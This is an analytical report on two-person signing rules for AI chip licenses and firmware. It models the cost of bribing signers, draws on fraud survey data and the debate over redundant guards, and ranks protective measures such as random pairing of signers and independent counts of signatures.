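In the earlier example with $20 million bribes and a 10% chance of acceptance, requiring two independent signers instead of one cut the highest exposure cost a buyer could tolerate from about $42 million to about $3.6 million. If the second signer approves half of all requests without reading them, the buyer can bribe the first signer alone and succeed 5% of the time instead of 1%, which raises the limit to $20 million. If the second signer approves 90% of requests unread, the limit is about $38 million, close to what it was with one signer.

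With these numbers, the buyer does better not to bribe the second signer if that person approves more than about one in ten false requests. A regulator may gain more from getting the second signer to read the requests than from raising that person's salary.

### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has the largest collection of cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own organizations, in 143 countries and territories. Nearly half involved more than one perpetrator.

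| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median loss divided by number of perpetrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $108,000 or less |

Collusion is therefore common, but much of it does not involve a second approver. When someone else took part, that person was another employee in 48% of cases, and otherwise usually a vendor or customer. A kickback from a supplier to a purchasing manager counts as a fraud with two perpetrators even if no colleague had to approve the purchase. If the 48% applies to all the cases with several perpetrators, then a little under a quarter of all frauds involved two or more employees, some of whom would not have been approvers.

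Survey respondents also named the weakness that had let the fraud happen. A third blamed a lack of internal controls and 18% a lack of management review, so at least half of the frauds apparently faced no working second check. Another 19% said someone had overridden existing controls. An override could involve a bribed colleague, but it could equally be a boss telling a subordinate to sign.

Frauds with several perpetrators cause the largest losses, but a two-person rule that worked well would produce the same pattern, so the loss figures aren't evidence that such rules fail. Suppose 100 employees would each steal $55,000 if they could act alone, or $5.5 million in total. The company then requires a second approval. Ninety of them give up, while the other ten each find a partner, and each pair steals $125,000. Every remaining fraud now involves collusion and the median loss has more than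 doubled, but the total has fallen to $1.25 million. It would take 44 such pairs to match the original loss.

A chance to steal $1 million also gives an employee more reason to recruit a partner, and more money to offer one, than a chance to pad an expense claim. The survey asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated, which probably makes collusion look more common and more expensive than it is.

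The survey supports the earlier argument that reporting matters more than the second bribe. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. Even so, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, which would be too late for a one-year supply of chip licenses.

Organizations that rotated jobs or required vacations had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that didn't, which fits the laboratory evidence for rotation. Organizations that paid whistleblowers rewards had only slightly lower losses than the rest, $100,000 compared with $108,000, although they detected fraud in 8 months instead of 12. These are correlations, and organizations that rotate staff probably have better controls in general. The rewards may also have been much smaller than the share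 of fines that Congress is considering paying whistleblowers in export cases.

### When more guards mean less security

Scott Sagan, Bunn's coauthor on the insider guide, had earlier warned that adding people can make a facility less secure. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He gave three reasons why they might backfire:

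- **Shared failures.** An extra guard could be the one working with the terrorists. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with aircraft engines, where a spare helps if one engine stops but also adds another engine that could catch fire and bring down the plane.
- **Slackened effort.** People do less when they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because of switches installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it.
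- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks. A regulator with two signers might start granting much longer licenses.

If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and one may be enough to do serious harm. Requiring a second signer doesn't add the same danger, because a corrupt signer still needs the other's signature. Enlarging the pool of people allowed to sign does increase the danger. Two honest signers can also both wrongly approve a license, for instance if they rely on the same database and someone has removed the buyer's chips from its list of missing chips.

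Less careful checking by each signer is the more serious problem for a two-person rule. If one careful signer would catch 90% of false requests, two equally careful signers working independently would catch 99%. But if each relaxes and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, which is worse than one careful signer. Two signers do better than one careful signer only if each catches more than about 68%.

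Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning, not a proof. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. In Bunn's version, each new guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and the force's effectiveness no longer collapses. The table shows both versions, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

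| People | Each addition subtracts 15 points (Sagan) | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Even on Sagan's numbers, two people do better than one or any larger number. His argument is much stronger against adding a fifth signer than against adding a second. But these percentages are assumptions, and Bunn points out that there is no public data on how strong the effects are at real facilities. He adds that a larger staff can make a two-person rule possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

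In Ghaffarzadegan's summary of other replies, Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the drawbacks of redundancy, while Carroll thought redundancy's most important effect was to make people feel safe. Ghaffarzadegan's own computer simulation supported the first two of Sagan's mechanisms. Overcompensation did not make redundancy backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to an infiltrator. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, it tests the argument's consistency more than its truth.

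Norman adds that when a security rule gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated employees are the ones who get around it. In a licensing office, this may matter more than any of Sagan's three problems. A conscientious signer with 500 legitimate customers waiting for licenses might share a password so that a colleague's day off doesn't shut down a data center.

### Frauds that leave no file

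Known cases of insider theft can't show how well two-person rules work, because no record includes the employee who thinks about stealing, realizes that a colleague would have to sign, and drops the idea. Suppose investigators know of ten cases in which insiders beat a two-person rule. If 1,000 people had seriously considered it, the rule stopped 99% of them, but if only 12 had, it stopped about 17%.

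The records also leave out frauds that nobody discovers. Walker's spying went undiscovered until 1985, and might have remained so if his ex-wife had kept quiet. Even known cases often stay private. Organizations in the ACFE survey referred only 54% of frauds to law enforcement, and 35% of those that didn't refer a case cited fear of bad publicity. A chip company that caught an employee selling a signature would have the same fear, though it might have a legal duty to report the sale.

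A regulator could fill part of this gap by mixing false requests in with the real ones and counting how many the second signer approves. This would show whether the rate is above or below the one in ten that matters in the example. The signers must not know which requests are tests. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, the security contractor told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and collected $2.2 million in bonuses for its results. Properly concealed tests would measure how attentive signers are, but would reveal very little about what they would do if someone offered them $20 million.

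## Setting the value of a signature against the cost of two bribes

Two bribes for firmware that removes chip limits would cost about $27 million, and the firmware could be worth $3 billion in its first year on 100,000 chips, so the price of the bribes would not stop the deal. The risk that a signer reports the offer would probably stop a commercial smuggler, but probably not a government.

### Four scenarios

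The table below compares four things a buyer might want: one license renewal for 1,000 chips, a year of licenses for 10,000 chips, firmware for 100,000 chips, and a copy of the signing key itself. A copied key would work on every chip that accepts it, assumed here to be 450,000, the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The table values all of them as B300s, which overstates their value.

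Each scenario has three unlocking values:

- **Low:** somebody will sell the buyer a firmware flaw that unlocks the chips for $20 million. A single renewal is too small to justify buying a flaw, so its low value assumes that power failures waste half the allowance.
- **Middle:** prices are those of April 2026, when a smuggled replacement cost about $31,000 per chip per year. For the year of licenses, there is also a 10% chance each month that the regulator notices.
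- **High:** a B300 rents for $7.19 an hour, the late November figure from an index that covers more than 200 data center companies, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Nobody discovers the fraud, and there is no cheaper alternative.

Each of the two officials who sign licenses stands to lose $7.8 million, and each of the two engineers who sign firmware or guard the key stands to lose $13.5 million. The chance of punishment is 10% for one renewal, 50% for firmware, and 70% for a year of licenses or a stolen key. Each person approached has a 10% chance of accepting a bribe, whatever the other does. Exposure would cost a smuggler $100 million and a state $1 million.

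| Scenario | Value: low, middle, high | Two minimum bribes | Highest exposure cost worth risking, at the middle value | Smuggler | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One renewal, 1,000 chips | $0.3 million, $0.6 million, $1.2 million | $1.7 million | None | Bribes cost too much | Bribes cost too much |
| A year of licenses, 10,000 chips | $20 million, $187 million, $630 million | $36 million | $1.5 million | Reporting risk stops it | Goes ahead |
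| Firmware, 100,000 chips | $20 million, $3.1 billion, $6.3 billion | $27 million | $31 million | Reporting risk stops it | Goes ahead |
| Signing key, 450,000 chips | $20 million, $14 billion, $28 billion | $63 million | $141 million | Goes ahead if it can collect 71% of the value | Goes ahead |

Money alone would be enough in the last three scenarios, unless a cheap flaw is for sale. The two bribes together cost 19% of the middle value for a year of licenses, 1% for firmware, and less than 0.5% for the key. A firmware buyer could pay both engineers ten times their minimum and still keep more than 90% of the value.

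Requiring a second signer makes the most difference when the smuggler wants firmware. With one signer, the smuggler would go ahead, because the deal would be worth attempting at any exposure cost up to $346 million. With two, that limit falls to $31 million. A smuggler who wants a year of licenses would stay away even with one signer, because the limit for that deal is only $19 million.

A stolen key looks profitable even for a smuggler, but a smuggler is unlikely to control or supply most of 450,000 chips. A government might, because it could give licenses to every company holding smuggled hardware. That government need not be China's. Stan reports that one vendor in Shenzhen says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

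### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the highest exposure cost a buyer could accept. A smuggler goes ahead if the figure is above $100 million, and a state if it is above $1 million.

| Change | Year of licenses | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.5 million | $31 million |
| Chance of punishment rises to 90% | $0.5 million | $29 million |
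| Late November prices instead of April | $3.4 million | $63 million |
| Each signer has a 5% chance of accepting | $0.4 million | $7.8 million |
| Each signer has a 20% chance of accepting | $6.3 million | $129 million |
| 10% accept, 30% report, 60% refuse quietly | $4.6 million | $94 million |
| Second signer accepts 80% of the time if the first does | $13 million | $270 million |
| A flaw takes three months and $20 million to find | $0.9 million | $10 million |
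| A flaw is for sale now for $20 million | None | None |

The relationship between the two signers matters most. If the second signer is a trusted colleague of the first, a smuggler would go ahead with the firmware deal. The second signer's chance of accepting only has to rise from 10% to 31% for the smuggler to do so.

If some of the people approached refuse the bribe without reporting it, the smuggler's decision on firmware is close. It changes once fewer than about 28% of those approached would report the offer.

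The chance of punishment matters much less here than for a single insider offered a small bribe. It would have to exceed 92% before bribing two officials cost more than a year of licenses is worth, and 99% before bribing two engineers cost more than the firmware is worth.

The price premium rose more than fivefold between April and late November, but the limit on exposure cost only doubles, because by November the value of a working chip was set by rents rather than replacement costs. If rents inside China are as high as Moonshot's disputed contract implies, the limit for firmware would be $94 million to $107 million, and the smuggler could choose either option.

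The state's exposure cost is a guess. If it were $10 million, a state would no longer buy the year of licenses but would still buy firmware.

### What each protective measure would change

The table ranks seven measures, roughly by how much they reduce the exposure cost a buyer could accept. It assumes that the regulator licenses a million chips and has ten people who can sign.

| Measure | Year of licenses (now $1.5 million) | Firmware (now $31 million) | Cost to legitimate customers |
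|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing of signers | None | $0.7 million | Some delays when few signers are available |
| Independent count of signatures | None | $29 million | Reporting and unannounced inspections |
| Cap of 1,000 chips per approval | None for one approval, no change if the same pair signs them all | $40,000 for one approval, no change if the same pair signs them all | More approvals, and a list of chips for every firmware update |
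| Signers in separate organizations | Falls from $13 million to $1.5 million if they were trusted colleagues | Falls from $270 million to $31 million if they were trusted colleagues | Either organization can hold up a renewal |
| One-week license terms | $0.2 million | No change | 52 renewals per chip per year |
| 14-day delay | $0.8 million | $16 million | Up to $24 million for a new cluster of 10,000 chips |
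| $50,000 raise for each signer | No change | No change | About 50 cents per chip per year |

Random pairing works well in both scenarios. Two corrupt signers in a pool of ten have a one in 45 chance of being drawn together. A year of licenses would need a new draw for each monthly batch, and a batch is worth $26 million, less than the two bribes would cost.

If firmware signers are drawn after somebody has submitted the exact file, an honest signer will almost certainly see it. But if they learn of the draw before the file is submitted, a corrupt pair can wait until it is drawn. With one release a month, the pair has a 24% chance of being drawn together within a year, and the limit rises from $0.7 million to about $7 million.

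The $0.7 million figure also assumes that honest signers recognize doctored firmware. If each of them misses one bad image in ten, the buyer does better to bribe one signer and hope the other misses the doctored image. The limit is then about $9 million, which is enough for a state. Random pairing therefore needs signers who can examine firmware, and a small team may not have ten of them.

An independent count is the best protection for licenses. Suppose it raises the regulator's chance of noticing from 10% to 50% a month and the chance of punishment to 90%. The licenses would then be worth $52 million, less than the $140 million cost of the two bribes.

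The count has to match device IDs, because a comparison of totals could easily miss ten thousand extra chips in a million, or 1%. Someone outside the licensing office also has to check that customers still have the chips they claim. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act would let a smuggler prepare, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

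Location checks would help too, although the industry disputes whether they are practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia staff told him, though never in writing, that the company could implement the checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

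A count does little about firmware, which needs only one signature.

**A cap on chips per approval** would be useful even though each license already names only one chip. A million chips on weekly licenses would need 52 million licenses a year, and nobody will read those one by one. Petrie envisages immediately signing requests from pre-authorized chips, so in practice people would approve lists of chips and a machine would sign the licenses. With a cap of 1,000 chips per list, there would be about 1,000 lists to approve each week. If every list needs two of the ten signers, each signer would approve 200 a week, or 40 a day, which is enough to tempt them to stop reading the lists.

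For firmware, the cap would let an image run only on chips named in a separate signed list. The hardware that starts the chip would have to check the list, because doctored firmware would skip the check. Existing chips may not support this check.

The cap is weak by itself because a corrupt pair of signers can sign 100 lists as easily as one. It works when combined with random pairing, which would draw a new pair of signers for each list.

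**Separate organizations** make it less likely that the signers are old friends. In the table, this only offsets the harm from a close relationship, so two strangers in one office would be just as safe. But a regulator can't easily tell whether two signers are friends, while it can see that they work for different organizations.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the license signing key as the real authority. It suggests that the holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must reach a threshold. O'Gara and colleagues list multi-party licensing as an area for further research. Requiring two signatures instead of one is simple for the chip, which only has to verify both, but harder for customers, because a dispute or outage at either organization could stop their chips. Accepting signatures from any two of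 three organizations would reduce that risk but let a buyer avoid the most honest one.

Short license terms make licenses less valuable if someone checks before each renewal. With weekly licenses and a 10% chance of discovery each week, the buyer would get about ten weeks of computing on average, worth $60 million. Short terms have no effect on firmware that omits the license check.

Selling chip functions by license isn't new. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses for certain processor features. Weekly renewal is more demanding, because three years of licenses would burn 156 fuses, which may be more than a chip has to spare. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes new chips that use random one-time numbers to prevent licenses from being reused.

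A one-day outage at the licensing office would cost a customer with 10,000 idle B300s about $1.7 million at the November rent. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips, and failed renewals would do the same. If one renewal in 100,000 failed, that customer would have about five failures a year, and each might interrupt a training run across the whole cluster. Letting customers keep a spare week of licenses would prevent most of this, but it would also give a dishonest buyer an extra week.

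**A delay** helps only if someone uses the time to check for fraud. The figures in the table assume a 50% chance that an outside reviewer spots the fraud within 14 days. To enforce the delay, the reviewer could hold the signed file until the period ends, or the license could carry a start date, as in *Resourced Authority*. A start date, like an expiry date, would need a tamper-proof clock.

Customers could request routine renewals two weeks early and lose nothing. The $24 million comes from a new cluster of 10,000 B300s sitting idle, which the owner could avoid by applying before the chips arrived. Firmware updates are harder to delay because some fix security holes that attackers are already using. They would need an emergency exemption, and a corrupt signer would claim that the doctored image was an emergency.

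**Higher pay** comes last by a wide margin. Even the $870,000 raise considered earlier would lower the limit for licenses only to $0.9 million, just enough to deter the state, and would leave the limit for firmware at $31 million. Higher pay may also make people more loyal or more willing to report an offer, but the calculation leaves this out, and there is no good estimate of the size of the effect.

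A regulator on a limited budget should start with the independent count for licenses and random pairing for firmware. Neither burdens customers much. Weekly terms are worth adding for customers in countries with a lot of smuggling, but would be hard to justify for an American cloud company with a good record.

### Protecting the key itself

None of these approval measures would stop someone who already had a copy of the key. That person could sign licenses on any computer, and the regulator's count would show nothing unusual.

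The usual protection is a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. A corrupt pair would then have to return to the device for each signature, where the count and the random draw apply. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the designs of most high-performance chips appear to go against important security practices, including the use of these modules.

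Petrie's 2024 design keeps the matching public key in the chip's firmware, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting it in memory that nobody can modify. A firmware signer would then have one less thing to sell, but the manufacturer couldn't replace the public key if the private key leaked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that fixing flawed security features could mean replacing millions of chips. At the April US price, each million B300s would cost about $69 billion.

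Requiring signatures from two keys in separate modules would reduce this risk, since a thief would need both keys. Building the license check into the hardware, as Petrie's 2025 design does, should also make firmware that removes the limits much less useful. The hardware check would apply only to future chips, and in 2024 Petrie estimated that a hardware-based version was two to four years away.

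### Are the figures too uncertain to use?

Many of the inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured how often a chip-license signer would accept $20 million, and the high value for firmware is more than 300 times the low one. A reader could reasonably conclude that the tables look precise but provide little information.

The exact limits do deserve little trust. It is more useful to ask how wrong an input would have to be to change a decision:

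| Conclusion | What would reverse it |
|---|---|
| One renewal isn't worth two bribes | Value three times higher, or a chance of punishment below about 4% |
| A smuggler won't buy firmware | Value about three times higher, or more than an 18% chance that each signer accepts |
| A state will buy firmware | Value 25 times lower, or less than a 2% chance that each signer accepts |
| A smuggler won't buy a year of licenses | More than a 63% chance that each signer accepts |
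| A state will buy a year of licenses | Value about 27% lower, or less than an 8% chance that each signer accepts |

The conclusion about a state and a year of licenses is too close to rely on. The conclusion about a smuggler and firmware is better supported but far from safe, particularly if the signers know each other. The other three conclusions would hold even with fairly large errors.

The ranking of the measures is also less sensitive to the value of firmware than the limits are. Doubling that value doubles the limit with or without random pairing, so the proportional benefit of random pairing stays the same. A small raise is useless at any plausible value of firmware, because the bribes are such a small part of that value.

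One finding does depend on a single unknown, which is whether a working flaw is for sale for $20 million. If it is, two bribes are too expensive in all four scenarios, and the two-person rule has nothing to protect against. A regulator could learn something about this by paying researchers to look for flaws, as Petrie recommends.

### Would a buyer choose a cheaper route?

Bribery is not the obvious route today, because smuggled chips need no license. PC Gamer reports that the Wall Street Journal claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached a Chinese AI company through an Indonesian telecoms provider, which paid around $100 million for them. That is about $43,500 per chip, and the buyer didn't have to bribe a signer.

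The cost of bribery for comparison is more than the bribes. It also includes the risk of failure. With the same assumptions as before, firmware would have to be worth at least this much for the attempt to make sense:

| Buyer | One signer | Two signers |
|---|---|---|
| State | $23 million | $126 million |
| Smuggler | $914 million | $9.9 billion |

A smuggler who could get the computing another way would probably do that rather than pay the bribes. A state with 100,000 locked chips has fewer good alternatives. Buying the same number at the Indonesian price would cost about $4.3 billion, if the state could still find that many without a license check.

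Renting abroad has become difficult. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. A buyer could also file a false license application through a front company, which might cost very little. But a license obtained this way would face the same count and inspections as one from a bribed official, and it wouldn't provide firmware.

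The most serious alternative to bribery is again a software flaw. A state that already knew of one would have no reason to approach an insider. But if finding one took three months while 100,000 chips stood idle, the state would lose about $1 billion, so bribing the insiders for $126 million would be cheaper.

The objection therefore holds for smugglers and for the present, but not for a government whose chips have stopped working and whose hackers have found no flaws. If a flaw costs $20 million, a regulator gains little by raising the cost of bribery from $126 million to $500 million, and would do better to spend the money on testing the firmware. If testing makes flaws scarce, the signers become the weakest point, and random pairing becomes much more valuable.
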